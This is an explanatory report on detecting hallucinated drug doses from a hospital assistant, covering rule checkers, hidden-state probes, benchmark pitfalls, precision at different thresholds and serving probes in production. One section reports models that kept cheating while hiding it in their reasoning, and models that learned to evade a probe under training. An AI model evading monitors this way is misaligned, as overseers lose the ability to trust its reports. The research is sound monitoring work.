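Some policies are precise enough to write as logic. The current limit for dorvacillin could become:

drug = dorvacillin AND kidney failure → dose ≤ 250 mg AND interval ≥ 12 hours

Amazon Web Services sells one such service, Automated Reasoning checks. The customer uploads a policy document, a language model drafts logical rules from it, and staff can review and correct them. When the assistant answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into values for the variables in the rules. A logic solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or is merely compatible with them. In the 500 mg example, the pharmacist would see which rule the answer violated, which is more specific than a score.

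The solver's deduction is exact, but the translation into logic may be wrong. A doctor might write "eGFR 12", a laboratory value that indicates kidney failure. If the language model doesn't translate this as kidney failure, the rule won't apply and the solver will find no violation. A rule drafted from the 2021 guideline would also approve 500 mg. This method suits a short list of dangerous drugs whose limits a named person keeps current, but not doctors' open-ended questions.

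### Costs and the outdated guideline

Semantic entropy can take more model calls to group the answers than to sample them. Software can compare each new answer with one answer from every existing group, in both directions, so ten answers need 18 comparisons if they all agree and 90 if they all differ. A small NLI model can make these comparisons with little compute, and if the answers are doses, ordinary code can compare them instead.

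| Check | Extra work | What the pharmacist sees | Would it catch 500 mg copied from the 2021 guideline? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfCheckGPT | 5 to 10 new answers, plus one comparison per sentence and answer | A score and any conflicting answers | Probably not |
| Semantic entropy | 10 answers and 18 to 90 comparisons | A score for the question, and the groups if displayed | Probably not |
| Stated confidence | None, or one call | A percentage | Probably not |
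| Claim-level lookup | One call to split the answer, at least one per claim, and 3 to 107 searches | A verdict and a passage for each claim | Yes, if it finds the 2024 limit and the judge notices the conflict |
| Groundedness checker | One call per answer or per claim | The supporting or conflicting passage | No |
| Rule checker | At least one call to translate the exchange | The violated rule | Yes, if the rule contains the 2024 limit |

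## Probes that flag false claims while the model writes

Sampling ten answers or searching the web for each claim takes time, and a doctor may read a dose before the check finishes. A probe uses hidden states that the model computes anyway, so it can score each token as the model writes it. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), a probe took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while generating the answer took 4.3 seconds. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on models with up to 70 billion parameters, and their method has the best evidence on large models.

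### Labelling names, dates and citations

To train a probe, the researchers first needed long answers with the false details marked. They wrote about 20,000 prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and famous people, and asked each model to include as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date, number or citation in the answers, labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and briefly explained why. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations.

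They chose such details, which they call *entities*, because the labeller can copy them word for word. Every token in an entity then gets that entity's label. Systems like SAFE rewrite an answer into separate claims, which breaks the link to the original tokens. A detector for entities can also flag an error before the sentence ends.

The labeller had to judge each entity in context, so a real date attached to the wrong event counts as false. Judging individual entities works less well when the error is in how real things are related. For example, in "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy and the year both exist, and the labeller marked the whole phrase.

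Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $5,600 for the 8,000 long answers used for each of the two main models. A hospital might avoid some of this cost, because a probe for one model did about as well when the researchers trained it on another model's labelled answers.

### From hidden states to a score

The simplest probe is linear. For token *i* with hidden state hᵢ, it computes

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

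The vector w contains one weight for each number in the hidden state, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, so the model doesn't change. The researchers read the hidden states from a layer 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it.

Suppose the model writes "250 mg every 6 hours" and only the 6 is wrong. The labeller marks the whole phrase as false, but the probe should react mainly to the 6. If training required a high score on every token, it would penalise the probe for staying low on "mg" and "every". The researchers therefore combined two terms:

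L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ cᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

Here y is 1 for a false entity and 0 otherwise, and *s* runs over the entities. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which equals −log p when y is 1 and −log(1 − p) when y is 0. The factor cᵢ is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 for all others, which keeps ordinary words from dominating the total.

If the probe gives the 6 a score of 0.9, "250" a score of 0.1 and the other three words 0.05 each, the first term adds up to about 11.4 before weighting. The second term is only 0.11, because one token in the false phrase has a high score. For a correct phrase, the second term is small only if every token scores low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative one in each entity.

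A stronger version of the probe adds *LoRA adapters*, small sets of trainable parameters inserted into the model's earlier layers, which can change what the model writes. When the adapters were trained without a penalty for such changes, Llama-3.1-8B's answers won only 36% of comparisons against the original model's, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalising changes in the model's next-token probabilities prevented both declines and lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

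### Results on long answers

On Llama-3.3-70B, both probes beat semantic entropy on every test. The last column gives the share of false items that the probe with adapters found at a 10% false positive rate.

| Test | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Linear probe (AUROC) | Probe with adapters (AUROC) | False items found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
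| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probe was not trained on the medical questions, so that row is the most encouraging for a hospital. The mathematics result is surprising because the researchers trained the probe on names and dates rather than calculations. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones.

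Even with an AUROC of 0.90, users would still have a lot to check. Suppose a treatment plan contains 40 details, of which 4 are false. At the 10% setting, the probe would flag about 3 of the false details and 3 or 4 of the 36 true ones, so roughly half of the highlights would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues call this insufficient for production use.

One experiment stopped the model whenever a token's probe score passed 0.5 and replaced its answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA's hard questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76% without the probe and got 28% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. Out of 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 or 10, but correct answers fell from about 21 to 9 or 10. That could be worthwhile for drug doses, since a pharmacist can look up a missing answer.

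More complex probes may help somewhat. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and raised the AUROC on long answers from Qwen2.5-7B from 0.90 to 0.95. But at a 10% false positive rate, the share of hallucinations found rose only from 69% to 70%. The AUROC and accuracy figures in their table are also identical to four digits, so one of the two columns is probably wrong.

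### How label errors limit the scores

All the AUROCs for long answers measure how well the probe predicts Claude's labels rather than the truth. A human who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. With so few items, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%.

In the test with planted errors described earlier, Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It missed the other 19.4% of the errors because it never marked the phrases containing them; it correctly labelled every phrase it marked that contained a planted error. Since the evaluation scores only marked entities, a probe's score doesn't drop when it misses an error that Claude also missed.

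Claude's false flags can also lower a detector's measured score. Suppose 200 of 1,000 details are false and Claude makes errors at the same rates as in the planted test. It would correctly label 161 details as false, miss 39, and wrongly label 126 true details as false. A detector that classified every detail correctly would disagree with 126 of the 287 "false" labels, and its measured AUROC would be only about 0.78.

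The actual probe scored an AUROC of 0.90. Claude's labels may have been more accurate on real answers than on the planted ones, or the probe may have learned some of the systematic errors in Claude's labels. For example, "insufficient information" counted as false, so the probe could have learned to flag obscure but true details. A pharmacist might then see more false alarms on rare drugs, while the AUROC would count those flags as correct.

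Obeso and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 answers. The AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B rose slightly, from 0.933 to 0.941. This suggests the choice of labeller matters little, but two Claude models that both search the web may make many of the same mistakes.

### Reading a second model's hidden states

A hospital can't attach a probe to a closed model, but it can give that model's finished answer to an open model and probe the open model's hidden states instead. Obeso and colleagues found that this usually lowered AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. Larger models made better detectors, but the text they wrote was harder to check.

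Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) developed this approach for RAG systems in *Grounding Probes*. A second model, the *observer*, reads the retrieved documents, the question and the answer in one pass without generating text. The method takes the observer's hidden states from a layer near the middle of the model and averages them over the answer's tokens. A linear probe then uses this average to estimate the probability that the documents fail to support some part of the answer.

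The researchers trained the probe on 15,090 answers in which people had marked the unsupported words. This set was so small that an unrestricted probe nearly memorised it, but reducing each averaged state to 512 numbers prevented most of this. On 2,700 test answers, the AUROC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

These figures are not directly comparable with Obeso and colleagues' 0.90. The grounding probe rates each answer as a whole, and *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes perform worse when they have to locate each false token. The test also mixed answers from six models, some of which made far more errors than others, so distinguishing weak models' answers from strong ones' raised a probe's score. When each model was scored separately, the best average AUROC was 0.857, and the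 AUROC for GPT-4, a closed model, was 0.811.

Asking the observer whether the answer contained anything unsupported worked much worse, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap. But Obeso and colleagues got similar AUROCs, 0.58 to 0.68, when they asked models about sentences in the models' own long answers. Hidden states seem to contain information about errors that is missing from a model's yes-or-no reply.

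Averaging the probe's score with that of LettuceDetect, a small model that marks unsupported words, raised the overall AUROC to 0.924. Unlike the grounding probe alone, the combination would also show a pharmacist which words to check.

The grounding probe would still not flag the outdated 500 mg, and neither would any other check against the supplied documents. Rathmayr and colleagues make no claim about medicine, law or finance, and all six models they tested date from 2023.

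An outside model may also be able to locate errors by itself. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained probes to find the first token of each false passage. Probes on an outside model could match or beat probes on the model that wrote the text, even when the outside model was smaller. The task is hard, though. Among probes on the writing model, the most precise reached 54% precision and found only 23% of these first tokens. The models that wrote the test answers were all small, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters.

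### Asking the model to correct itself

Software can return a flag to the model instead of showing it to the pharmacist. In the Goodfire paper *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tested this on Google's open model Gemma-3-12B. They reused Obeso and colleagues' prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label about five million details. They counted only the 23% labelled "not supported" as hallucinations, leaving out another 12% for which there was too little information.

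The resulting system works as follows:

1. One probe finds where each factual detail begins and ends.
2. Another estimates the probability that the detail is false.
3. If the estimate is at least 0.7, software asks the model whether to maintain, correct or retract the detail.
4. The software inserts any correction or retraction into the answer, and the model continues from there.

Two more probes grade the corrections and retractions. Prasad and colleagues used these grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. They estimate that grading the first 300 steps with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. After training, the same probes also help choose the best of 32 candidate corrections.

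Together, these steps reduced hallucinations by 58%. The paper's detailed results make it possible to follow the reduction in an average answer:

| Stage | False details per answer | Reduction, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model without the probes | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 |
| After counting the corrections and retractions themselves | 7.4 | 13 |

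Training the model therefore accounts for only 10 of the 58 points, and the other 48 depend on running the probes alongside it. A hospital that used the trained model without the probes would get a 10% reduction.

The 35 points come from the effect of early corrections on the rest of the answer. These corrections stop the model from building on an error and may make it more careful in general. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a company article about the same work, reports that inserted corrections produced a 24.9% reduction of this kind even in the untrained model. The model also stated slightly fewer details, about 59 per answer instead of 64, but that drop is too small to explain most of the effect.

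Many errors still got through. The probes flagged 56 out of 100 false details. The model corrected about 12 of these and properly retracted 20, but handled the other 24 badly.

The detailed results also show that training made the model more likely to abandon true details, which would worry a hospital. When the probes wrongly flagged a true detail, the original model maintained it 29% to 44% of the time. In the three runs behind the 58% figure, the trained model never did, probably because training gave no reward for maintaining a detail. The probes raised a little under one such false alarm per answer. If the probe wrongly flagged a correct dose of 250 mg, the assistant would probably retract it or replace it with another number.

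### Does training against a probe spoil it?

When OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. This suggests that a model rewarded when a probe flags fewer of its claims might learn to change its hidden states to avoid being flagged, while still making just as many false claims.

Critics want to reserve methods that read hidden states for testing finished models, because they fear that using them in training would make those tests unreliable. In *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026), Neel Nanda, a co-author of Obeso and colleagues' paper, argues that researchers should find out how easily this happens, since nobody yet knows. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, which could push a model towards hidden states that no probe can read.

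Goodfire's main reply is that its probes grade the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as that copy reads what the model in training has written. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text. When Prasad and colleagues then ran the grading probes on the trained model's own hidden states, the probes chose corrections about as well as before.

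In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-author Tom McGrath adds that when training went on too long, the model's text became incoherent before the probes stopped working. But he advises against using the method to train frontier models yet. In the same interview, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, acknowledges that researchers at FAR AI found other training set-ups in which models learned to evade a probe.

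The reply is convincing for this experiment, which trained a fairly small model for 360 steps. It is less informative about the probes that flag false details, because those never supplied the reward. A model could also learn wording that scores well on the grading probes without being true. Gemini's web searches should catch most of these cases, but the researchers used nearly the same labelling procedure to train the probes and to evaluate the result, so the probes and the evaluation could share the same errors.

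### What a highlighted number explains

Suppose the assistant shows a pharmacist "500 mg" with the 500 highlighted. The highlight means the probe gave that token a high score because the model's hidden state there resembles its hidden states at details the labeller marked false. The pharmacist can't learn from the score what the correct dose is or which source contradicts it. The labeller, Claude, wrote a reason for each label, but Obeso and colleagues trained the probe only on the labels, so the probe can't reproduce the reasons.

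The highlight is therefore neither a justification nor a causal explanation. The probe could give the same score because the drug's name never appeared in the model's training data, the model is uncertain about the dose in kidney failure, or the detail is true but obscure. Engineers could list the numbers in the hidden state that contributed most to the score, but few of them mean anything alone.

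The absence of a highlight is weak evidence that a dose is safe. Cheang and colleagues found that internal signals often miss false answers based on a strong association, such as the association between a drug and its usual dose. Obeso and colleagues' probe doesn't specifically target conflicts with supplied documents, and it can't detect that a newer guideline exists.

A highlight can still save time by showing where to look. Software could search the manufacturer's current documents for each highlighted detail and display the relevant passage beside it. If the search found the 2024 notice, the pharmacist would have a specific reason to reject 500 mg. This would take far fewer searches than checking every claim. But at a 10% false positive rate, more than a quarter of the false details in a long answer would not be highlighted, so the software would not search for them.

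## Testing a detector before relying on it

Suppose a vendor offers the hospital a detector with a published AUROC of 0.91. That score comes from one set of questions, one way of labelling the answers and often a single model. The hospital will use the detector on its own questions and documents. When researchers changed conditions like these, scores often fell substantially.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

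*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a smaller selection on 11 other open models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a false one, so the hidden states could reflect differences in wording between the two answers even if the model had no information about which was true.

To measure this, they built a control that compares the words of the false answer with those of the correct one, giving rare words more weight. It uses no information from a model. The control had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used dataset whose false answers were written by ChatGPT. It scored 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. One of the researchers' probes scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model answered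 the questions freely.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. They report F1, which combines *recall* (the share of false answers that a detector flags) and *precision* (the share of its flags that are right) into a score between 0 and 1. A small model that they trained as a detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on two datasets of errors that models had made without being asked to. If the hospital tested a detector on wrong doses that it had asked a model to write, the detector's score would probably be too high.

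*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that false answers tend to be longer and to vary more in length. For Llama-3.1-8B, variation in length across ten answers detected false answers almost as well as semantic entropy did, with an average AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.77.

The other two datasets Hussain and Kantarcioglu used, RAGTruth and HaluBench, did not include the answers in the prompt. On HaluBench, which covers several fields, only *supervised* probes, which are trained on answers already labelled true or false, did well. Two of them reached 0.91, while no method without labels exceeded 0.68.

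The paper's scores need some caution because some are inconsistent. One probe scores 0.55 on the medical dataset in one table and 0.89 in another. The text control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in the main results but about 0.50 in a figure. If 0.77 is right, wording could account for a good part of the 0.91.

### Opposite results on RAGTruth

Rathmayr and colleagues trained and tested their grounding probes on RAGTruth, a set of nearly 18,000 human-labelled answers by six models from 2023. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and they call it an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use hidden states. However, two of their own results fall outside that range, at 0.39 and 0.78. The 0.78 came from a probe that measures how much the hidden states vary across ten sampled answers.

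Yet the grounding probes, which also use hidden states, reached 0.88 to 0.89. The two studies set up their probes very differently:

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu, main probe | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers for training | About 400 | 15,090 |
| Answers for testing | About 100 | 2,700 |
| Numbers describing each answer | 49,164 | 512 |
| Layers | Four, 60% to 85% of the way through | One, just past the middle |
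| Model that supplied the hidden states | Llama-3.3-70B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter | Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 16 bits |

The most likely main cause is too little training data for such a large probe. With more than 120 numbers for every training answer, a linear probe can fit the training set using coincidental patterns that don't recur in new answers. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they skipped the reduction to 512 numbers and kept the default settings. Their test AUROC fell to between 0.79 and 0.85, even with 15,090 training answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu penalised large weights, which should have helped, but their RAGTruth results were still unstable with all 400 training answers.

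The other differences look too small to explain the gap. Using the final layer lowered scores by only 0.05 to 0.08 in Rathmayr and colleagues' work. The small test set matters more for interpreting the scores. If about 31 of the 100 test answers contained hallucinations, a detector that guesses would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62. Scores of 0.43 to 0.57 are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, but a probe as good as the grounding probes would almost never score that low.

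Another possibility is that the labels didn't match the answers being tested. RAGTruth's human labels apply to answers from 2023, but *PARALLAX* describes RAGTruth as a test in which the model responds freely. If the probes received new answers from Llama-3.3-70B with the old labels, most methods would score near chance however good they were. The paper doesn't make clear whether this happened.

Training the larger probe on all 15,090 answers would probably settle the question. Until someone does, calling RAGTruth unsolved seems too strong. A few hundred labelled answers may not be enough to train a probe for the hospital, even though about 250 were nearly enough on TruthfulQA and 20 on HaluBench in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests. To check, the engineers could train on larger and larger parts of their data and see whether the score is still rising when they use all of it.

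### Scores that come from the type of question

Another weakness of RAGTruth as a benchmark is that it mixes question answering, summarising, and describing structured data in words. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its answers on the data task and in about half on the other two. In the paper's tests, a rule that flags every answer on the data task and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71, while three published methods scored 0.70 to 0.75. One of those methods scored 0.73 overall but only 0.40 to 0.64 within the individual tasks.

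The same thing could happen in a hospital. If the assistant makes more mistakes about children's doses than about storage temperatures, a detector that merely recognises questions about children will get a respectable overall score, but it would not help a pharmacist work out which of two children's doses is wrong.

The grounding probes do better on this check. With the largest observer, their average AUROC within the three tasks was 0.86, and 0.88 when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length. The probes must therefore be using more than the task and the answer's length.

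### Detectors on new kinds of questions

A detector can also work on the questions it was trained on and fail on others. Dubanowska and colleagues trained several detectors on RAGTruth answers and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For Llama-2-7B, the AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.55. Training on one RAGTruth task and testing on another gave 0.45 to 0.65. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) also found that detectors trained in one domain did not generalise, and warned against assuming that one system will work everywhere.

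The probes of Obeso and colleagues are the best counterexample. They had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91 on medical questions that were kept out of training. The training prompts also covered medicine, though, and the training and test sets shared the same long format and the same labeller, Claude. These similarities don't explain the good results on mathematics, which suggest that some of the signal is more general.

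Rathmayr and colleagues tested their probes, trained on RAGTruth, on HaluEval. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. The question-answering scores are weak evidence because HaluEval's false answers are unusually easy to spot. The low scores on summaries are more worrying because the training data included summaries.

Such failures may occur partly because probes learn shortcuts, such as answer length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove these shortcuts. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether that word was right. Correct and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe couldn't make this prediction from length or style alone.

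These probes were trained only on trivia questions, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval questions that the models answered freely, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. The probes beat ordinary ones in five of six comparisons, so removing shortcuts probably helps, but the two kinds of probe also used hidden states from different tokens, which may explain some of the difference. The scores are still too low for checking doses.

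The variety of the training data probably matters too. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 answers from five models, while Dubanowska and colleagues used much narrower data. Bhandari and colleagues also cite two studies in which training on several datasets at once improved transfer. A detector trained on long medical answers might therefore work on questions about dorvacillin, but one trained only on trivia probably wouldn't.

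### Recalling a fact and getting it right

A detector's score also depends on which errors the test contains. Cheang and colleagues found that internal signals often miss associated errors, such as recommending a drug's usual dose for a patient who needs a different one. In LLaMA-3-8B, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated ones. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.63 and 0.92. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and only weakly indicate whether the answer is true.

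Their measurements suggest why. In a late layer of LLaMA-3-8B, the hidden states for unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with each other, where 1 means the same direction. For correct answers and associated errors, the similarity was only about 0.2, and the two groups overlapped. A probe can therefore learn to recognize unassociated errors, but there is much less to distinguish an associated error from a correct answer. Even after training on both kinds of error, AUROC on the mixture was only about 0.8.

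This can make a published score too optimistic for common drugs. If the true claims stay the same, a detector's AUROC on a mixture of errors is the average of its AUROCs on each kind of error, weighted by how common that kind is. By this calculation, the best LLaMA-3-8B probe would score 0.93 on the least popular subjects, where about 1% of the false answers were associated, and 0.86 on the most popular subjects, where 29% were.

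The study covers short sentence completions by two small models, so the effect may be weaker in long answers or larger models. Obeso and colleagues did not report separate results for the two kinds of error, so their high averages could hide the same weakness.

### How many flags are right

Even if a published AUROC holds up in the hospital, it doesn't tell a pharmacist how often a flag is right. That also depends on the *base rate*, the share of claims that are false. If the base rate is π, the recall is r and the false positive rate is f, then

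precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 claims, of which 500 are false, and the hospital can choose between two thresholds. These numbers are assumed, but the first threshold's performance is close to that of Obeso and colleagues' best probe on long answers.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 70% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1% |
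| False claims flagged | 350 | 200 |
| True claims flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Total flags | 1,300 | 295 |
| Precision | 27% | 68% |
| False claims missed | 150 | 300 |

Even with a false positive rate of only 10%, nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms because there are 19 true claims for every false one. If the assistant improved and only 100 claims were false, precision would fall to 7% at the sensitive setting and 29% at the strict one, so the same detector would look worse to its users.

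The sensitive setting seems better for doses if someone has time to check the flags. It catches 150 more false claims than the strict setting and raises 855 more false alarms, or 5.7 for each extra error caught. If checking a flag takes two minutes, catching each extra error takes about 13 minutes, which is worthwhile if it prevents a seizure. The strict setting makes more sense for claims that do little harm when wrong, such as the year a drug was approved.

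The choice also depends on who reviews the flags. At two minutes each, the sensitive setting's 1,300 flags take 43 hours to review, and the strict setting's 295 take about 10. A pharmacist with forty orders waiting may start dismissing flags because most of them are wrong. If reviewers recognised fewer than 57% of the errors flagged at the sensitive setting, they would stop fewer than the 200 errors that careful reviewers could stop at the strict setting. The hospital could have software look up each flagged dose first and send unresolved cases to a second pharmacist who has time set aside for them.

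At either setting, the detector misses at least 150 false claims, so unflagged doses still need the usual checks. For a short list of dangerous drugs, pharmacists should look up every dose.

A detection threshold that works elsewhere may fail in a hospital. *HalluScan* tuned thresholds in one field and applied them in another. Models hallucinated in 93% of the answers about science but only 2.5% of those about common sense. Thresholds tuned on fields with many hallucinations had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar fields, but only about 0.06 on common sense, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.05.

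### A test on the hospital's own answers

The hospital needs its own labelled sample of real staff questions and the assistant's answers to them, including many about common drugs in unusual patients. Some answers should be based on long guidelines, because every detector that Chen and colleagues tested performed worse when the supplied text exceeded 5,000 characters.

At least two pharmacists should label each claim against current references, with a third to settle disagreements. In Chen and colleagues' study, individual annotators were only about 77% accurate after two rounds of training, but pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Labelling with a language model is cheaper but can be very misleading. One detector, itself a language model, had an F1 of 0.93 against a language model's labels but 0.69 against the human labels.

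Labellers can easily miss wrong numbers. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examined 1,546 RAGTruth cases in which a second round of labelling disagreed with the first. The first round had found no hallucination in 676 of them. A quarter of the newly marked passages contained errors in numbers or logic, and numerical errors are the ones that matter most in a dose.

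For estimating recall, the number of false claims in the sample matters more than the sample's total size. If the sample contains 50 false claims and the detector flags 35, its measured recall is 70%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. With 200 false claims and the same measured recall, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. If 5% of claims are false, finding 200 false ones means labelling about 4,000 claims.

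It takes less work to label every flagged claim and a random sample of the others. In the example above, the pharmacists could label the 1,300 flagged claims and 1,000 of the 8,700 unflagged ones. If they found 17 false claims among those 1,000, the detector would have missed about 150 in total.

The engineers should then try simple text-only rules on the same claims, such as flagging the longest answers, rare drug names or every dose for a child. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector's score as suspect if it beats their text control by less than 0.05. If the hospital's detector is no better than one of these rules, the hospital might as well use the rule.

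The hospital should report the detector's results separately for each topic, such as kidney doses and drug interactions, and for standard doses given to atypical patients. If the sample contains only six false claims about kidney doses, the hospital knows very little about how well the detector catches them and should label more claims on that topic.

The hospital should choose the threshold on one part of the sample, then write down that threshold and the lowest recall it will accept before scoring the rest. Otherwise it may pick a threshold that suits the test answers only by chance. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that picking the best of 84 combinations on their test data inflated F1 by only 0.007, but they had 2,700 test answers. Chance would have a larger effect in a sample of a few hundred.

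Finally, the hospital should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the assistant's model. A probe on that model's own hidden states will probably need retraining. Rathmayr and colleagues found that even a change in numerical precision between training and use lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. A probe on a separate observer model is less sensitive to the update. When they left one of the six RAGTruth models out of training, the observer probe's AUROC on that model's answers fell by at most about 0.02.

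The threshold may still need to change, because those six models hallucinated in anywhere from 9% to 56% of their answers. The hospital can reuse its questions for the new test, but the pharmacists will have to label the new model's answers.

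## Running detection and explanation in a live service

In the hospital's own test, the detector ran on stored answers while engineers watched. In a live service, it has to check answers for many people at once without long delays, and the software has to handle detector crashes. If a dose harms a patient, investigators may ask months later why the detector did or didn't flag the dose.

### Getting access to hidden states

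Closed models don't expose their hidden states, so a hospital that wants to use a probe can run an open-weight model on its own servers. Its engineers can then read every layer and keep the same version for as long as they like. But they also have to operate the model, and it has to be good enough at answering dosing questions.

The hospital could also keep the closed model and run a smaller open model beside it as an observer. Obeso and colleagues found that this usually reduces accuracy only slightly. The observer needs its own graphics processor and processes each answer after the closed model has written it, so the hospital's software must hold the answer back until the observer has finished. Text-only checks, such as looking up each claim, don't need hidden states, but they are slower.

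The last option is for the provider to run the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes for its Gemini models, and reports that the findings informed probes now running in public versions. Those probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, so the provider would have to train a different one to detect hallucinated doses and pass its scores on to the hospital. The hospital would need the scores to test the probe on its own labelled answers; otherwise it would have to take the provider's word for how well the probe works.

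### Matching each row to its patient

Most research tools for reading hidden states run one experiment at a time. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) explains why these tools don't work in a live service and presents a free software library that does.

Serving one user at a time would leave most of a graphics processor idle, so programs such as vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models, use *continuous batching*. In each step, the server runs the model once on tokens from many requests, including both prompts being processed and answers being generated. Each layer outputs its hidden states as one large table with a row for every token, but the table doesn't show which request a row belongs to. Requests also join and leave between steps, so a request's rows can change position from one step to the next.

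Undercurrent works out the owner of each row from vLLM's schedule. For each request, the schedule gives the number of tokens already processed, c, and the number in this step, n. The request's n rows come directly after the previous request's rows and correspond to positions c to c + n − 1 in its text. An invented step might look like this, counting from zero:

| Request | Already processed (c) | This step (n) | Rows | Positions |
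| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A nurse's question, which the model is still reading | 512 | 4 | 0 to 3 | 512 to 515 |
| The dorvacillin answer | 900 | 1 | 4 | 900 |
| A discharge summary | 2,040 | 1 | 5 | 2,040 |

If the dorvacillin prompt has 880 tokens, positions from 880 onwards belong to the answer, so row 4 contains the answer's 21st token. In the next step, the nurse's question might need only one row, which would move the dorvacillin answer to row 1. A tool that kept reading row 4 could then score another patient's text and attach the result to the dorvacillin answer.

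Even when a tool reads the right row, the numbers in it can be wrong. To save time, vLLM's version of the Llama models postpones an addition at the end of each layer and returns two tables that must be added to give the hidden state the probe was trained on. A simple tool would take only the first table. The probe would still produce a score between 0 and 1, so nobody would notice the mistake from the output. Undercurrent adds the two tables, and Khatri tests this by comparing the result with that of an ordinary research library. The two results must agree to within 0.1%, whereas using only the first table produces errors about as large as the values themselves.

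Undercurrent is not ready for every hospital. Khatri calls its vLLM part experimental and has validated it only with the model running in a single worker process. Llama-3.3-70B, on which Obeso and colleagues got their best results, needs about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. On 80 GB processors, engineers would have to split it between workers, which Undercurrent rejects unless they override the check. The model would fit if compressed to 4 bits, but engineers would also need to train the probe on the compressed version, since Rathmayr and colleagues found that a mismatch in precision lowers accuracy.

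Bigger models add further difficulties. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* points out that the models companies deploy have more complex architectures than research models, reason over many steps, and call other software.

### Stopping an answer or only recording it

Undercurrent can run a probe *inline* or *asynchronously*. With an inline probe, the server waits for the score and can stop the answer. An asynchronous probe works through a queue of hidden states in the background, so it doesn't delay the answer but can't stop it either.

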